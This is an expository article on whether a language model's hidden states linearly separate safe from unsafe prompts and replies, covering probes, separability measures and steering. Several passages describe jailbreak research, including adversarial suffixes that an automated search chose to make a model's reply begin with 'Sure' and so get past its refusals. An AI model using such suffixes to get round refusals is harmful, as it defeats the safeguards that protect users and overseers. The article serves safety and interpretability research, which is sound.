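# Linear separability of safe and unsafe outputs in a language model's final hidden states, and what it implies for steering

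## How a hidden state becomes an output, and what separable means

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word or word fragment. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. Researchers have searched the long lists of numbers that the network computes between prompt and reply for whatever distinguishes these requests from ordinary ones. Each list can be treated as a point in space, and many studies report that a flat boundary separates the safe cases from the unsafe ones. Steering methods move the point while the model runs, to try to make the model's output safer. It is far from obvious that the separation justifies steering, and much of the difficulty lies in establishing what exactly the points are.

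### From prompt to probabilities

When a user types "Write a text message that tricks my grandmother into telling me her bank PIN," the software splits the request into tokens, which are the words and word fragments in the model's fixed vocabulary, and looks up a starting vector for each one. Each vector has d entries, where d is several thousand in the models safety researchers usually study.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the step at each layer as a sum:

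state after layer k = state after layer k − 1 + attention output + feed-forward output

A token's hidden state is the vector the model holds for that token after a given layer. The attention part computes its output from the states of the current token and the tokens before it, so the last token of the request carries information about the grandmother and the PIN. The feed-forward part works on one token at a time. Each layer adds to a running total, so a vector that a researcher adds at layer 10 is still a term in the final sum, though it also changes what the later layers compute.

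The hidden state after the last layer is the final hidden state, h. The model computes one for every token of the prompt, but the first token of the reply depends directly only on the one at the last position. (In a chat model that position usually holds a marker that opens the reply, not one of the user's words.) A matrix U, the unembedding matrix, turns h into scores. U has one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the score of token t, its logit, is the dot product of that row with h: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The full list of logits is therefore Uh. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one:

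p(t) = exp(uₜ · h) / Σₛ exp(uₛ · h)

Suppose that "I", which would open a refusal such as "I can't help with that", gets a logit of 5, and "Sure" gets a logit of 3. The ratio of their probabilities is exp(5 − 3), about 7.4 to 1. Adding 10 to every logit would not change this ratio, because only differences between logits affect the probabilities. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) builds its analysis on this fact. The difference here is the row of U for "I" minus the row for "Sure", multiplied by h, so it is a linear function of the hidden state. Xu also points out that the final hidden state is a convenient place to study interventions because only U and the softmax come after it, so no later layer can compensate for a change.

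The model also normalises h before applying U. Xu describes this as dividing the state by its own scale and multiplying each entry by a learned weight. The Llama and Qwen families use a version called RMSNorm; the older Pythia models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries. Theoretical work often omits this step. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024), for example, writes the output as the softmax of U times the final hidden state. For many purposes the omission matters little. One can fold the learned weights into U, and with RMSNorm the scale is a positive number that stretches or shrinks all the logits together, so it affects how lopsided the probabilities are but not which of two tokens is more likely. The omission matters more when steering adds a large vector to h, because this also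 changes the scale. The shorthand Uh treats the weights as part of U and the scale as constant.

The model then picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token. A 200-token reply therefore involves 200 final hidden states, and steering that determines the first token does not necessarily determine the later ones.

### Boundaries and pushes in two dimensions

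If d is 2, for example, each hidden state can be plotted as a point on graph paper. Suppose three unsafe cases are at (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4), and three safe ones are at (0, 3), (2, 5) and (4, 7). The two groups lie on parallel diagonals, with the safe one three units above the unsafe one. The line y = x + 1.5 separates them, with every safe point above it and every unsafe point below.

In d dimensions, the counterpart of the ruler's edge is a hyperplane, the set of points h for which w · h + b = 0, where w is a vector of weights and b is a number. Two sets of points are linearly separable if some hyperplane has all of one set on one side and all of the other set on the opposite side. On the graph paper, w = (−1, 1) and b = −1.5 separate the dots, because w · h + b is 1.5 for every safe dot and −1.5 for every unsafe one. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states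 to predict a label. A linear probe consists of a w and a b, and the sign of w · h + b shows which side of the hyperplane a hidden state h is on.

The margin is the gap between the two classes along the direction w that separates them. With w scaled to length one, it equals the lowest safe score minus the highest unsafe score, which here is 3/√2, or about 2.1. The margin depends on the direction as well as the points. Measured straight up the page, the lowest safe dot is at 3 and the highest unsafe dot is at 4, so the gap is −1 and no horizontal line separates the two streaks, even though they are linearly separable.

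The mean difference is the average hidden state of one class minus that of the other. Here the average safe dot is (2, 5) and the average unsafe dot is (2, 2), so the mean difference is (0, 3), which points straight up the page. So the mean difference and a separating direction can differ even with only six dots. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) describe much the same pattern in a real model's hidden states, where the best probe tilts away from the mean difference because the points within each class spread further in some directions than in others.

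Steering means changing hidden states while the model runs, usually by replacing h with h + av, where v is the steering vector and a sets the strength. A common choice for v is the mean difference between states of desired and undesired text. This method is called contrastive activation addition, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) uses it throughout. In the graph-paper example, adding (0, 3) to the unsafe dot at (4, 4) moves it to (4, 7), where there is already a safe dot, and raises its probe score from −1.5 to 1.5. Steering was used before it was applied to safety. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) uses a plane that divides words inside a relative clause from words outside one, and moves a word's state across it.

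A graph-paper plot cannot show whether the reply changes, because that depends on how U, or the layers in between if the push comes earlier, transforms the new point. Steerability is how much a behaviour changes per unit of steering strength. Bhattarai and Alhanai measure it as the slope of a straight line fitted to the logit of the desired answer minus that of the undesired one, plotted against steering strength. A side effect is a change that the same push causes in outputs unrelated to the behaviour. Some side effects are hard to avoid because the logits of unrelated tokens also depend on h.

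### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual reason to expect a flat boundary is the linear representation hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) describes this informally as the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in some space of vectors, and identifies at least three interpretations of it in the literature. The first is that differences in a concept are parallel, so the step from "king" to "queen" points the same way as the step from "man" to "woman". The second is that a linear probe can measure a concept, such as whether the output will be in French. The third is that adding a suitable vector can change one concept, such as switching the output from English to French, without changing others. If harmfulness were a direction in all three senses, a probe could detect it,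 moving the hidden state along a matching direction could remove it, and steering across a boundary would need no further justification.

Park and colleagues prove connections between the readings, but only under certain conditions and for a model whose output is the softmax of one vector times another. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that this covers only the last layer. It also argues that the hypothesis, as commonly used, is hard to refute. The strong form, that models represent all features as directions, already has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak form claims this only for some features, so a defender can always answer a counterexample by saying that the feature isn't one of them. The survey recommends stating the claim for one feature in one model, at one place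 in the network and over one distribution of inputs, and specifying whether it concerns formation (a linear function can recover the feature from the state) or use (the rest of the computation depends on it).

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a probe and a steering vector are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores each as d numbers. Suppose the units of the first coordinate change so that the first entry of every hidden state becomes ten times as large. A steering vector is a displacement between states, so its first entry also becomes ten times as large, but the probe's first weight must shrink to a tenth to keep the scores the same. Adding a probe's weights to a hidden state therefore assumes a particular way of measuring lengths and angles, which the linear representation hypothesis does not supply.

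### Four kinds of safe and unsafe points

Lee and colleagues' requirement that researchers name the feature and the place is particularly hard to meet for safety, because "safe and unsafe points" can refer to at least four different collections, labeled (a) to (d) throughout.

In sense (a), the points are hidden states of prompts, typically at the last token, before the model has written anything. Each point is labeled harmful or harmless according to the request. Wolf and colleagues build one of their steering vectors from such a contrast, using harmful instructions from the AdvBench dataset and ordinary ones from ShareGPT.

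In sense (b), the points come from response texts. A researcher gives the model a request and a finished reply, then takes the hidden state at the reply's last token or the average over its tokens. The label describes the reply, which the model need not have written. In Bhattarai and Alhanai's datasets, for example, every prompt has one desired and one undesired completion. Wolf and colleagues use sense (b) for a model without safety training. Such a model agrees to both harmful and harmless requests, so contrasting the requests gives no direction towards refusal.

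In sense (c), the points are the rows of U for tokens that could begin a safe reply, perhaps "I" and "Sorry", or an unsafe one, perhaps "Sure" and "Here". These rows are the same for every prompt once the model is trained, though which tokens count as safe may depend on the question. Wolf and colleagues' theorem, which derives a guarantee about steering from separability, assumes separability in this sense. They acknowledge that steering vectors come from hidden states of queries rather than from answer tokens, but they expect these vectors to separate safe answer tokens from unsafe ones too. They offer measurements to support this expectation, but their proof assumes it.

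In sense (d), the points are again hidden states, labeled by what the model goes on to do. The researcher records the state at the end of the prompt, lets the model reply, and labels the state "complied" or "refused". Sadeghi and Becker use this method outside safety. They record the state before any answer to a factual question and label it by whether any of the model's six answers is correct. A (d) label depends on the model and its sampling settings, so the same prompt can get different labels for two models. The researcher also has to decide which prompts to include, because a refusal counts as safe if the request is harmful but is merely unhelpful if the request is harmless.

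The grandmother shows how far the labels can drift apart. Her grandchild's request is unsafe under (a) whatever happens next. If the model replies "I can't help with that", the hidden state at the end of that request is safe under (d). It is one point with one set of coordinates, and two datasets would give it opposite labels. Other continuations split the labels differently:

| What happens after the request | (a) prompt | (b) reply text | (c) first token | (d) what the model does |
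|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes "I can't help with that." | unsafe | safe | safe | safe |
| The model writes "Sure, I can help you talk to her about money, but I won't deceive her." | unsafe | safe | unsafe | safe |
| The model writes "I would pose as her bank", and carries on | unsafe | unsafe | safe | unsafe |
| A researcher attaches a scam message that opens with "Sure"; left to itself, the model refuses | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | safe |

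Separability in one sense does not establish it in another. Senses (a) and (d) are hard to distinguish because their labels usually agree. If a model refused every harmful request and answered every harmless one, both senses would sort the prompts identically, and nobody could tell from those data whether a probe had detected the harmfulness of the request or the coming refusal. Distinguishing them requires cases where the labels differ, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a harmful request past the model's refusal) and refusals of harmless requests.

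Inferring (c) from any of these is harder still, because (a), (b) and (d) concern where hidden states lie, while (c) concerns how the output changes when a state moves. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts lie far apart along some direction v, but the output layer's rows for "I" and "Sure" have the same dot product with v. A probe along v would classify the prompts perfectly. But adding v to the final hidden state, at any strength, would change both logits by the same amount, so the odds of refusing versus complying would stay the same.

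## How separability is measured, and when a perfect score means little

A probe can classify every prompt correctly even if the model itself does not separate safe requests from unsafe ones. Whether a perfect score shows such a separation depends mostly on how the number of prompts compares with the number of dimensions in the hidden state, and on whether the probe was tested on the prompts it was trained on.

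### From texts to a fitted probe

A researcher collects two sets of texts, labels them in one of the senses (a) to (d), and chooses a token position and a layer. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) used sense (a) and the last token of the prompt. They ran prompts from seven safety benchmarks through nine chat models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters, using each model's chat template, and stored the hidden state after every layer. They trained the probe on 70 percent of the prompts and tested it on the rest, keeping variants of the same prompt on one side of the split so that the test set contained no near-copies of training prompts.

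The next step is to fit a direction w and an offset b. Write μ₊ and μ₋ for the average safe and unsafe states, and Σ for the covariance matrix within the classes, which records how far states of the same class spread in each direction. The simplest choice is the mean difference, w = μ₊ − μ₋. Fisher's method uses w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), which turns the mean difference away from directions in which states of the same class already differ a lot. Logistic regression picks the w and b that minimise

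Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · hᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is +1 for a safe case and −1 for an unsafe one, and λ penalises large weights. A maximum-margin classifier, or support vector machine, picks the w with the widest gap between the classes, so only the points nearest the boundary affect it.

On the six graph-paper dots, the mean difference points straight up, while Fisher's method and the maximum-margin classifier both give the direction (−1, 1). Fisher's method requires inverting Σ, but each class lies exactly on a line, so Σ has no inverse until the researcher adds a small amount to its diagonal. The same problem arises with any 600 hidden states of 4,096 entries each.

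The researcher should choose a layer and a λ before scoring the probe on the test set. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, and testing a probe on each one and reporting the best test score partly selects for luck.

### The measures, and what each misses

| Measure | Formula | Six dots, straight up | Six dots, along (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | share of safe–unsafe pairs in which the safe case scores higher (ties count half) | 0.89 | 1 |
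| Discriminability index, d' | w · (μ₊ − μ₋) / √(average of the two within-class variances along w) | 1.84 | infinite |
| Margin | lowest safe score − highest unsafe score, with w of length one | −1 | 2.1 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² / (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋) | 0.84 | same (uses no direction) |
| Mean alignment | average cosine between μ₊ − μ₋ and each pair's own difference | 1 | same (uses no direction) |
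| Manifold capacity | 2 / N_crit | 1 | same (uses no direction) |

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Measured straight up the page, the safe dots score 3, 5 and 7 and the unsafe ones 0, 2 and 4, so one of the nine safe-unsafe pairs is in the wrong order and the AUROC is 8/9. A direction separates the points if and only if its AUROC is 1. Papers often use "separable" more loosely. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, trained logistic probes on hidden states from before the first reply token, got AUROCs above 0.9, and concluded that harmful intent is "largely linearly separable", meaning that the probes rank well with some overlap. AUROC also averages over all pairs, most of which may be easy. Sim and Park say that lexically obvious prompts dominate their overall figure, and the AUROC of every method they tried fell by roughly 0.07 on three harder benchmarks.

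The discriminability index d' can keep rising after AUROC reaches its maximum of 1, but it depends only on the scores' means and spreads, so a small group of jailbreaks deep on the safe side would hardly change it. If both classes' scores are normally distributed with equal variance, AUROC equals Φ(d'/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Goel and colleagues prove that if the hidden states are normally distributed with the same covariance Σ in both classes, and the classes are equally common, the best possible classifier is linear, uses Fisher's direction, and has an error rate of Φ(−d'/2). For example, an AUROC of 0.955 corresponds to a d' of about 2.4 and an error rate of 11.5 percent. Because normal distributions have infinite tails, the error under this model is above zero for any finite d', and perfect separation can occur only in a finite sample.

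The margin depends on just two points, and a single mislabeled prompt can turn it negative. Scaling every hidden state by some factor also scales the margin by the same factor, which makes raw margins from different layers or models hard to compare.

Bhattarai and Alhanai use the last three measures in the table, and found that the signal-to-noise ratio correlated best with steerability. The ratio's denominator adds up the variance in every dimension (Tr Σ₊ is the sum of the safe class's variances), including dimensions that a good probe would not use. If both streaks of dots become ten times as long but stay three units apart, the ratio falls from 0.84 to 0.0084, yet the line y = x + 1.5 separates the dots as well as before. Mean alignment has the opposite weakness. Each safe dot is directly above its unsafe partner, so the alignment is a perfect 1 however long the streaks are, even though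 a probe pointing straight up ranks more unsafe dots above safe ones as the streaks lengthen.

Manifold capacity is based on N_crit, the smallest number of randomly chosen dimensions onto which both classes can be projected and remain linearly separable with high probability. Compact, well-separated classes stay separable in few dimensions, so their capacity is high. The measure doesn't identify a usable direction, and a single stray point inside the other class's cloud of points makes separation impossible at any number of dimensions.

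### Why coin flips separate too

Suppose a researcher stores a 4,096-dimensional hidden state for each of 600 prompts and labels each one safe or unsafe by coin flip. A linear probe can still separate the two groups perfectly. It has 4,097 adjustable numbers, the weights and the offset, and has to satisfy only 600 equations of the form w · hᵢ + b = ±1. A solution exists for every possible sequence of coin flips as long as the points are in general position, which roughly means that they have no special alignments, such as three on one line in a plane.

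Thomas Cover worked out the general count in 1965. Of the 2ᴺ ways to divide N points in general position in d dimensions into two labeled groups, a hyperplane can produce

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If N is at most d + 1, the bracket contains all the binomial coefficients there are, the total is 2ᴺ, and every labeling is separable. With four points on graph paper the formula gives 14 of the 16 labelings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are those that put diagonally opposite corners together. Exactly half of all labelings are separable when N = 2(d + 1), which for 4,096 dimensions is 8,194 points. The change around that number is abrupt. At 7,000 points nearly every random labeling is separable, and at 10,000 almost none is.

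So perfect training accuracy on 600 prompts says nothing about safety. The other training measures can be just as misleading, because the solution to those 600 equations gives every "safe" prompt a score of exactly 1 and every "unsafe" one exactly −1. Its AUROC is 1, its d' is infinite and its margin is positive. (A strong penalty λ can stop a logistic probe short of this solution, but that depends on a setting the researcher chose.)

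The signal-to-noise ratio is more reliable. With random labels and n texts per class, it is about 1/n, or 0.003 for 300 texts per class. With only ten texts per class it rises to about 0.1, so values from datasets of different sizes aren't directly comparable. Manifold capacity has a similar floor. By Cover's count, random labels on 600 points stop being reliably separable below about 300 dimensions, which gives a capacity of about 0.007.

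### Held-out texts, control tasks and matched texts

The remedy is to test the probe on prompts it was not trained on. If the researcher trains on 420 of the 600 prompts and tests on the other 180, the coin-flip probe will score about 50 percent, give or take four percentage points. A perfect score on the 180 test prompts therefore rules out chance, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.7 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

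Testing a probe on held-out data doesn't rule out a shortcut that works on both the training and test data. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorisation alone. They gave each word a fixed random label, so a probe could do well on new sentences only by memorising which label went with which word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A safety version might label each topic at random, so that fraud counts as "safe" and cooking as "unsafe". If a probe could predict those labels for new prompts on the same topics, its success with the real labels could also come from recognising topics.

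Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, ran a simpler control on π0.5, a model that moves a robot in response to camera images and a written instruction. They trained some probes to predict task progress, defined as the fraction of the robot's run remaining, and others on shuffled labels. The probes trained on true labels did far better, even when the linear probe was replaced with increasingly large neural networks, which can memorise more.

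Bhardwaj and colleagues call a feature weakly decodable if a probe predicts it on new data from the same source as the training data. They call it strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still predicts it correctly after a researcher changes whatever the feature depends on. Their linear probe at the first layer had an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect prediction, but it failed the stronger test. When they changed an instruction such as "put the pear onto the plate" to ask for the apple instead, while the images still showed the robot handling the pear, the probe's output hardly changed. The probe was probably relying on the images rather than the instruction.

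They then trained another probe, at layer 10, on data that included examples with swapped instructions, which were all labeled as zero progress. This probe did respond to the swap, but its R² on ordinary data fell to 0.33. It seems debatable whether this counts as strong decodability. The zero-progress label stands in for a quantity they couldn't measure, and a probe could learn to predict it by detecting that the instruction doesn't match the scene.

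For safety probes, the corresponding test uses matched texts. For example, "Write a text message that tricks my grandmother into telling me her bank PIN" is paired with "Write a text message that warns my grandmother against telling anyone her bank PIN". The topic and most of the words stay the same, but the label changes from unsafe to safe. A probe that reacts to bank details would flag both, but a test set of scams and cake recipes would not reveal this flaw.

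### Hidden dimension and two-dimensional plots

More dimensions make any training set easier to fit, but Cover's result does not imply better scores on new texts. Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev found in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (July 2025) that scores on new texts also rise with dimension. They trained linear probes on last-layer states to distinguish prompts describing pleasant situations, such as a message from a crush, from prompts describing unpleasant ones, such as being stood up. They then tested the probes on emotions absent from the training set. Probes on models with more than about 2,000 hidden dimensions scored clearly higher than probes on narrower models. They used emotion rather than safety because the smallest models in the comparison had no safety-trained version.

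Teo and colleagues take this as support for the view that abstract concepts need a large enough space to have a linear representation. But the wider models were also larger overall and came from different families, so the comparison can't separate the effect of width from the effect of a generally better model. For theoretical support, they cite the fact that linear classifiers in D dimensions have a VC dimension of D + 1, meaning that they can fit every labeling of some set of D + 1 points but of no larger set. They also derive an upper limit, proportional to √(D/N) for N texts, on how well linear classifiers can match random labels. Both results are about how easily linear classifiers can fit labels, including meaningless ones, and neither explains why a probe would do better on unfamiliar emotions.

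The same paper shows that a two-dimensional plot can hide separability. Researchers often illustrate separability with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the states vary most, without using the labels. They plot the top two directions and colour the points by class. When Teo and colleagues did this for harmful and benign prompts in Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, a safety-trained model, the two classes overlapped. When they added the third direction, a plane separated them.

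An overlap therefore does not rule out linear separability, because the separating direction may account for little of the total variation. The six dots are an example. They vary most along a line that climbs steeply to the right, and on that line the unsafe dots, at 0, 2.8 and 5.5, are mixed with the safe ones, at 2.5, 5.3 and 8.0.

A clean gap in the plot is stronger evidence. A line drawn through the gap corresponds to a hyperplane in the full space, so the plotted states are linearly separable. Such a gap hardly ever appears by chance. By Cover's formula, only 359,402 of the 2⁶⁰⁰ possible labelings of 600 points in two dimensions are linearly separable. But the gap could just as well reflect differences in topic or prompt length, and it doesn't show that prompts outside the plot would also be separable.

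### When a linear readout must exist

Goel and colleagues also ask what would have to be true of a model for a linear probe to work on every input. They suppose that the hidden state for an input x is a sum of three parts:

h(x) = a y(x) + u(x) + ξ(x)

Here y(x) is 1 for harmful intent and 0 for benign intent, a is a fixed direction, u(x) is everything irrelevant to safety, and ξ(x) is noise. The lemma requires a vector w whose dot product with u(x) is the same number c for every input, and whose dot product with the noise never exceeds η in size. Benign inputs then score at most c + η, and harmful ones at least c + w · a − η. If w · a is greater than 2η, the second bound exceeds the first, and a threshold halfway between them classifies every input correctly.

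The six dots meet these conditions with no noise. Here u(x) is a position on the safe diagonal, and a = (0, −3) is the step down to the unsafe diagonal. The vector w = (1, −1) has an inner product of −3 with every safe dot and 0 with every unsafe dot.

The lemma explains less about why probes work than it appears to. It doesn't determine which part of a state belongs to u and which to ξ, so one can write any finite, linearly separable set of states in this form after the fact, by putting whatever is left over into ξ and choosing η to fit. The states from the 600 coin-flip prompts would qualify. The conditions are informative only when a has an independent meaning, for instance if the same a described the step from benign to harmful in every topic and language. Goel and colleagues say the conditions are sufficient, and they explicitly don't claim that all models or layers meet them exactly.

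### Reading every layer at once

All of this concerns one layer at a time. Sim and Park wanted to know what a probe gains from seeing all of them, and built Geometry-Lite to find out. At each layer it reduces the prompt's hidden state to a signed score, positive for safe and negative for unsafe. (They call this score a margin, but it belongs to a single prompt, unlike the gap between classes in the table above.) They compute it under three geometries:

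- The centroid score is the distance to the average unsafe state minus the distance to the average safe state. It is zero on a flat boundary at right angles to the mean difference.
- The nearest-neighbour score is the average cosine distance to the eight closest unsafe training prompts minus the same average for the eight closest safe ones. Its boundary can curve.
- The linear score is w · h + b from a logistic probe fitted to that layer, after rescaling each entry of the state.

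Each geometry gives a profile with one score per layer. Sim and Park summarise each profile in 13 numbers, including the final score, the lowest score, the share of layers on the unsafe side and the total movement towards it. A final logistic regression turns the 39 numbers into a probability that the prompt is unsafe.

Averaged over the nine models, Geometry-Lite reached an AUROC of 0.955 on held-out prompts from the same seven benchmarks. The best single layer reached 0.941 and the last layer 0.933, so the final hidden state is good for detecting unsafe prompts, but not the best. The benefit of using more layers is clearer at a fixed false-alarm rate. With a threshold that flags 5 percent of safe prompts, the best single layer caught 69 percent of the unsafe ones and Geometry-Lite caught 75 percent, so Geometry-Lite still missed a quarter of them despite its high AUROC.

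The 39 numbers did hardly better than a much simpler method, a logistic regression on the raw linear scores from all layers, which reached 0.954. They are more useful for showing where the signal is. Sim and Park also got 0.954 using only the numbers that describe position (how far the prompt is on one side, and for how many layers). An unsafe prompt typically stays on the unsafe side for many layers. The numbers that describe movement from one layer to the next reached 0.900 by themselves and added almost nothing when combined with position.

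On benchmarks the probe had seen in training, the linear scores alone gave 0.950 and the centroid scores 0.883. Sim and Park then trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh. When the seventh was one of the three hard ones, the order reversed, with 0.837 for the centroid scores and 0.825 for the linear scores. That difference is small, but a measure close to d' makes the reason clearer. In the later layers, the linear scores separated the two classes by 2.80 units of within-class spread on the training benchmarks and 0.85 on the new one, while the centroid separation fell only from 1.05 to 0.96. Some of the linear probe's drop may be ordinary overfitting, since logistic regression fits thousands of weights per layer to its training data, while the centroid method only computes two averages.

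## Where safe and unsafe prompts, responses and outcomes have been found to separate

Sim and Park's AUROC of 0.955 on held-out prompts is similar to what other researchers find when they separate harmful requests from harmless ones. There is much less evidence about responses and what a model does next. Few studies of either fit a linear probe, and even fewer test it on new cases.

### Prompts

The largest study of the last layer, *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025), is mainly about science. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues ran abstracts of scientific papers from six fields through 11 models, from the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Mistral Small (24 billion), and stored the last token's hidden state at every layer. For each of the 15 pairs of fields, they fitted a support vector machine with an extreme penalty on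 errors and called the pair separable only if the classifier made none. All 15 pairs were separable at the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, but none were in the two smallest GPT-2 models.

Saglam and colleagues describe no held-out test for these classifiers, but that matters less than usual because they had many more abstracts than dimensions. The widest model has 5,120 dimensions. By Cover's count, half of all random labelings of 10,242 points are separable in that many dimensions, and almost none are when there are far more points. The smallest pair of fields has 31,324 abstracts. The researchers dropped economics and quantitative finance because each had fewer than 4,000 abstracts, and some models would have separated them trivially.

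Two sets of texts can pass this test even if they differ only superficially. Saglam and colleagues also compared identical questions with and without a 15-token instruction to think step by step, and these two sets were linearly separable more consistently than texts from different scientific fields.

To study safety, Saglam and colleagues used WildJailbreak, a dataset of prompts that are either harmful or benign, and either direct or adversarial. Adversarial prompts wrap the request in the kind of story or role-play that jailbreaks use. The harmful and benign sets each contain 50,050 direct prompts and about 80,000 adversarial ones. They report that in the final layer of the chat models they tested, direct harmful and direct benign prompts form well-separated clusters, and both lie apart from the adversarial prompts, where harmful and benign overlap. They support this with a schematic drawing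 based on distances between the clusters, but give no support vector machine scores for the four types of prompt.

The scores they do give come from a six-layer neural network, which they trained on final-layer states of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and tested on 4,210 other prompts:

| Test prompts | Number | Network's verdict is "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, benign | 1,000 | 0 |
| Direct, harmful | 1,000 | 1,000 |
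| Adversarial, benign | 210 | 55 |
| Adversarial, harmful | 2,000 | 1,837 |

The AUROC for harmful against benign prompts is 0.981, but the direct prompts account for much of that high score. Among adversarial prompts, the network missed 8 percent of the harmful ones and flagged 26 percent of the benign ones as harmful. It classified every direct prompt correctly, even though WildJailbreak's direct benign prompts deliberately resemble unsafe ones in their keywords and topics. But language models wrote the direct harmful and benign prompts under different instructions, and the network could have picked up on a difference in style. The network can also learn curved boundaries, so its results don't show that a hyperplane would separate the prompts as well.

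Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) report how well linear classifiers score on held-out prompts in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, though for smaller models. They used four generative models with 1.1 to 3 billion parameters and four encoders, which turn text into vectors but don't write replies. For each dataset, they computed Fisher's direction at every layer from 250 safe and 250 unsafe training prompts. They picked the layer where this direction had the highest AUROC on 100 further prompts, trained a logistic probe and a support vector machine there, and tested both on the rest of the dataset. They repeated this with four different splits.

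The main measure is F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts that the probe flags. Flagging everything would give 0.67 on an evenly divided test set. The logistic probe on Llama 3.2 3B reached 0.99 for finance, 0.98 for law and 0.93 for education. It reached 0.80 to 0.83 for three kinds of social media prompts and 0.88 for prompt injections, which try to override a model's instructions. On ToxiGen, a collection of implicit hate speech, it reached only 0.75, and raising the training set from 250 to 5,000 texts per class moved F1 only from 0.756 to 0.766. Either a flat boundary at that layer can't separate implicit hate speech from safe text, or the labels are too noisy for any classifier to do much better.

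Ermellino and colleagues fitted a separate direction for each domain and for each of 16 languages other than English, so the "single direction" in the paper's title means one per dataset. Across those 16 languages, F1 with Llama 3.2 3B ranged from 0.75 to 0.84. The results support the claim that one direction per dataset is often enough, but they don't show whether finance and social media share a direction. Guard models that other developers had trained to flag unsafe text scored lower on every dataset, but unlike the fitted directions, they didn't get 500 training examples from the same source as the test.

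In BERT, an encoder, AUROC was already 0.97 for education and 0.98 for human resources at layer 0, before attention has combined information across tokens. The words in those prompts are apparently enough to separate most of them, so a high AUROC at a later layer doesn't establish that the model has computed anything about harm.

Ermellino and colleagues present another experiment as evidence that the direction has a causal role. They subtracted α times the probe's unit direction from the states of unsafe prompts and ran the probe again. At α below 4, nearly all the labels flipped to "safe", while random directions flipped hardly any. This would happen with any linear probe. The subtraction lowers the score w · h + b by α‖w‖, so the label flips once α exceeds the state's distance from the hyperplane. A random direction in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to w, so subtracting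 it barely changes the score. The model never writes a reply from the altered state, so the experiment can't show whether the direction affects the model's behaviour.

### Responses

For sense (b), *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) plots 1,024 replies by Llama 2 13B Chat to each of three harmful prompts, using the final-layer states averaged over each reply's tokens. Unsafe replies mostly cluster apart from safe ones, with some overlap. Because the replies being compared answer the same prompt, the topic of the request can't explain the clusters.

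However, the plots come without a classifier score and can't establish linear separability by themselves. Hajra and colleagues made them with UMAP, a nonlinear method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. A gap in a UMAP plot, unlike one in a PCA plot, need not correspond to a hyperplane in the full space. For example, UMAP could draw a ring of points and a cluster at its centre as two separate blobs, although no straight line divides them. Fitting a hyperplane to all 1,024 replies wouldn't be good evidence either, because Llama 2 13B's hidden states have 5,120 dimensions, enough for a hyperplane to separate the replies even if they were labelled at random.

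Even a good held-out score would be less informative for responses than for prompts. An averaged state carries information about the words of the reply, and a refusal shares few words with instructions for identity theft. A classifier that saw only the text could probably tell them apart too.

### Outcomes

To study whether a model refuses or complies, a researcher needs examples of both outcomes for similar requests. In *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, Jennifer Xu got both by attaching a suffix to each of 800 harmful requests. An automated search had chosen each suffix to make the reply more likely to start with a word such as "Sure". Llama 3.2 1B Instruct still refused 752 of the requests and complied with 47.

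Xu averaged the hidden states of the reply's first eight tokens at each layer. The study falls between senses (b) and (d) because the label describes what the model did, but eight tokens are enough for "I can't help with that", so the averaged state contains the start of the refusal. The signal-to-noise ratio between refused and compliant replies peaked at 0.275 at layer 9 of 16. Refusals of harmful requests were easier to distinguish from replies to benign requests, with a ratio of 0.568 at the same layer. The refusals were also much more alike than the compliant replies. On average, a refusal was 1.3 units from its five nearest training refusals, while a compliant reply was about 3 units from its nearest neighbours in either class.

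It would be a mistake to conclude from a ratio as low as 0.275 that no boundary exists. With 33 compliant and 526 refused replies in the training set, random labels would give a ratio of about 0.016, so the observed value is roughly 17 times the floor. At the same layer, a detector that compares a reply's distances to its nearest neighbours in the two classes had an AUROC of 0.96 on held-out replies. (That figure rests on only 14 compliant replies, and the detector isn't linear.)

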